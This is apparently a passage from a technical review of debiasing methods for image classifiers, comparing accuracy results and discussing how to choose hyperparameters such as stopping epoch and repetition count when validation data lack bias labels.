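On randomly coloured digits, which contain no shortcut, emphasising hard examples lowered the accuracy of both PGD and GA with ECS by a percentage point or less. Learning from Failure lost 2.7 points in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where it reached 95.1%, but only 0.3 points in the one by Ahn and colleagues, so the size of the drop seems to depend on the network and training set-up. Ahn and colleagues also used PGD to train on the unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs, where it reached 94.8%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary training.

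A correlated attribute can also be harmless because it is harder to learn than the label. Ahn and colleagues tested this by making colour the label and the digit the bias. PGD reached 98.9% at a conflict share of 0.5%, compared with 90.3% for ordinary training. Most conflicting images had small gradients in the auxiliary model, like the aligned ones, so PGD gave them little of the extra emphasis that might have pushed the network towards the digit's shape.

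These datasets are clean and fairly easy. The harm could be greater where the hardest examples are outliers or have wrong labels, as in some of the coreset experiments.

### Choosing settings without bias labels

Validation data with the same bias as the training data can lead to the wrong choice of model. Suppose the conflict share is 5%. One model classifies 99% of aligned images and 50% of conflicting ones correctly, while another classifies 95% and 85% correctly. The first has the higher validation accuracy (96.6% against 94.5%), but the second has the higher unbiased accuracy (90.0% against 74.5%).

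Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this can matter. On Waterbirds, they varied when Just Train Twice stops training the first network and how many times it repeats the images that network misclassifies. The table uses the runs in which the method did not amplify the poisoned images. The attack had almost no effect in those runs, so they are close to normal training.

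| Setting | Value | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping epoch | 40 | 76.8 | 91.5 |
| Stopping epoch | 60 | 81.4 | 91.0 |
| Stopping epoch | 80 | 82.2 | 91.3 |
| Stopping epoch | 100 | 83.3 | 91.0 |
| Stopping epoch | 200 | 84.5 | 90.0 |
| Repetitions | 20 | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Repetitions | 50 | 79.5 | 92.6 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 81.4 | 91.0 |
| Repetitions | 150 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

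Choosing by overall accuracy would select the worst of the five stopping epochs, 7.7 points below the best. It would also select 20 repetitions, 6.5 points below the best. The full loss from tuning without bias labels could be larger, because the researchers still used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training the final network.

When Ahn and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on part of the biased training data instead of using validation bias labels, it gained little on some datasets. On bFFHQ it reached 77.9%, against 77.8% for ordinary training. GERNE also depends on validation bias labels, as its 12-point fall on CelebA without them shows.

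For methods with fixed weights, the stopping epoch is often the most important setting, since memorisation gradually undoes their early gains. GA largely avoids this problem, and its balance constant γ matters little between 1 and 2. The confidence threshold η in ECS is harder to set without bias labels, because the right value varies between datasets. Zhao and colleagues tested sensitivity to η only on Colored MNIST with a 2% conflict share, so their tests do not show how much a poor choice would hurt results on photographs, where ECS already misses many conflicting images.

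PGD has only one setting of its own, the constant α in generalised cross-entropy, and Ahn and colleagues kept it at 0.7 on every dataset. On Colored MNIST, when 0.5% of the training examples conflicted with the bias, a low α hurt accuracy, although 0.7 and 0.9 gave nearly the same result. When 5% conflicted, accuracy varied by only 0.2 points for α from 0.3 to 0.9. PGD still needs a learning rate, a training length and suitable data augmentation, and biased validation data can lead to poor choices of those too.
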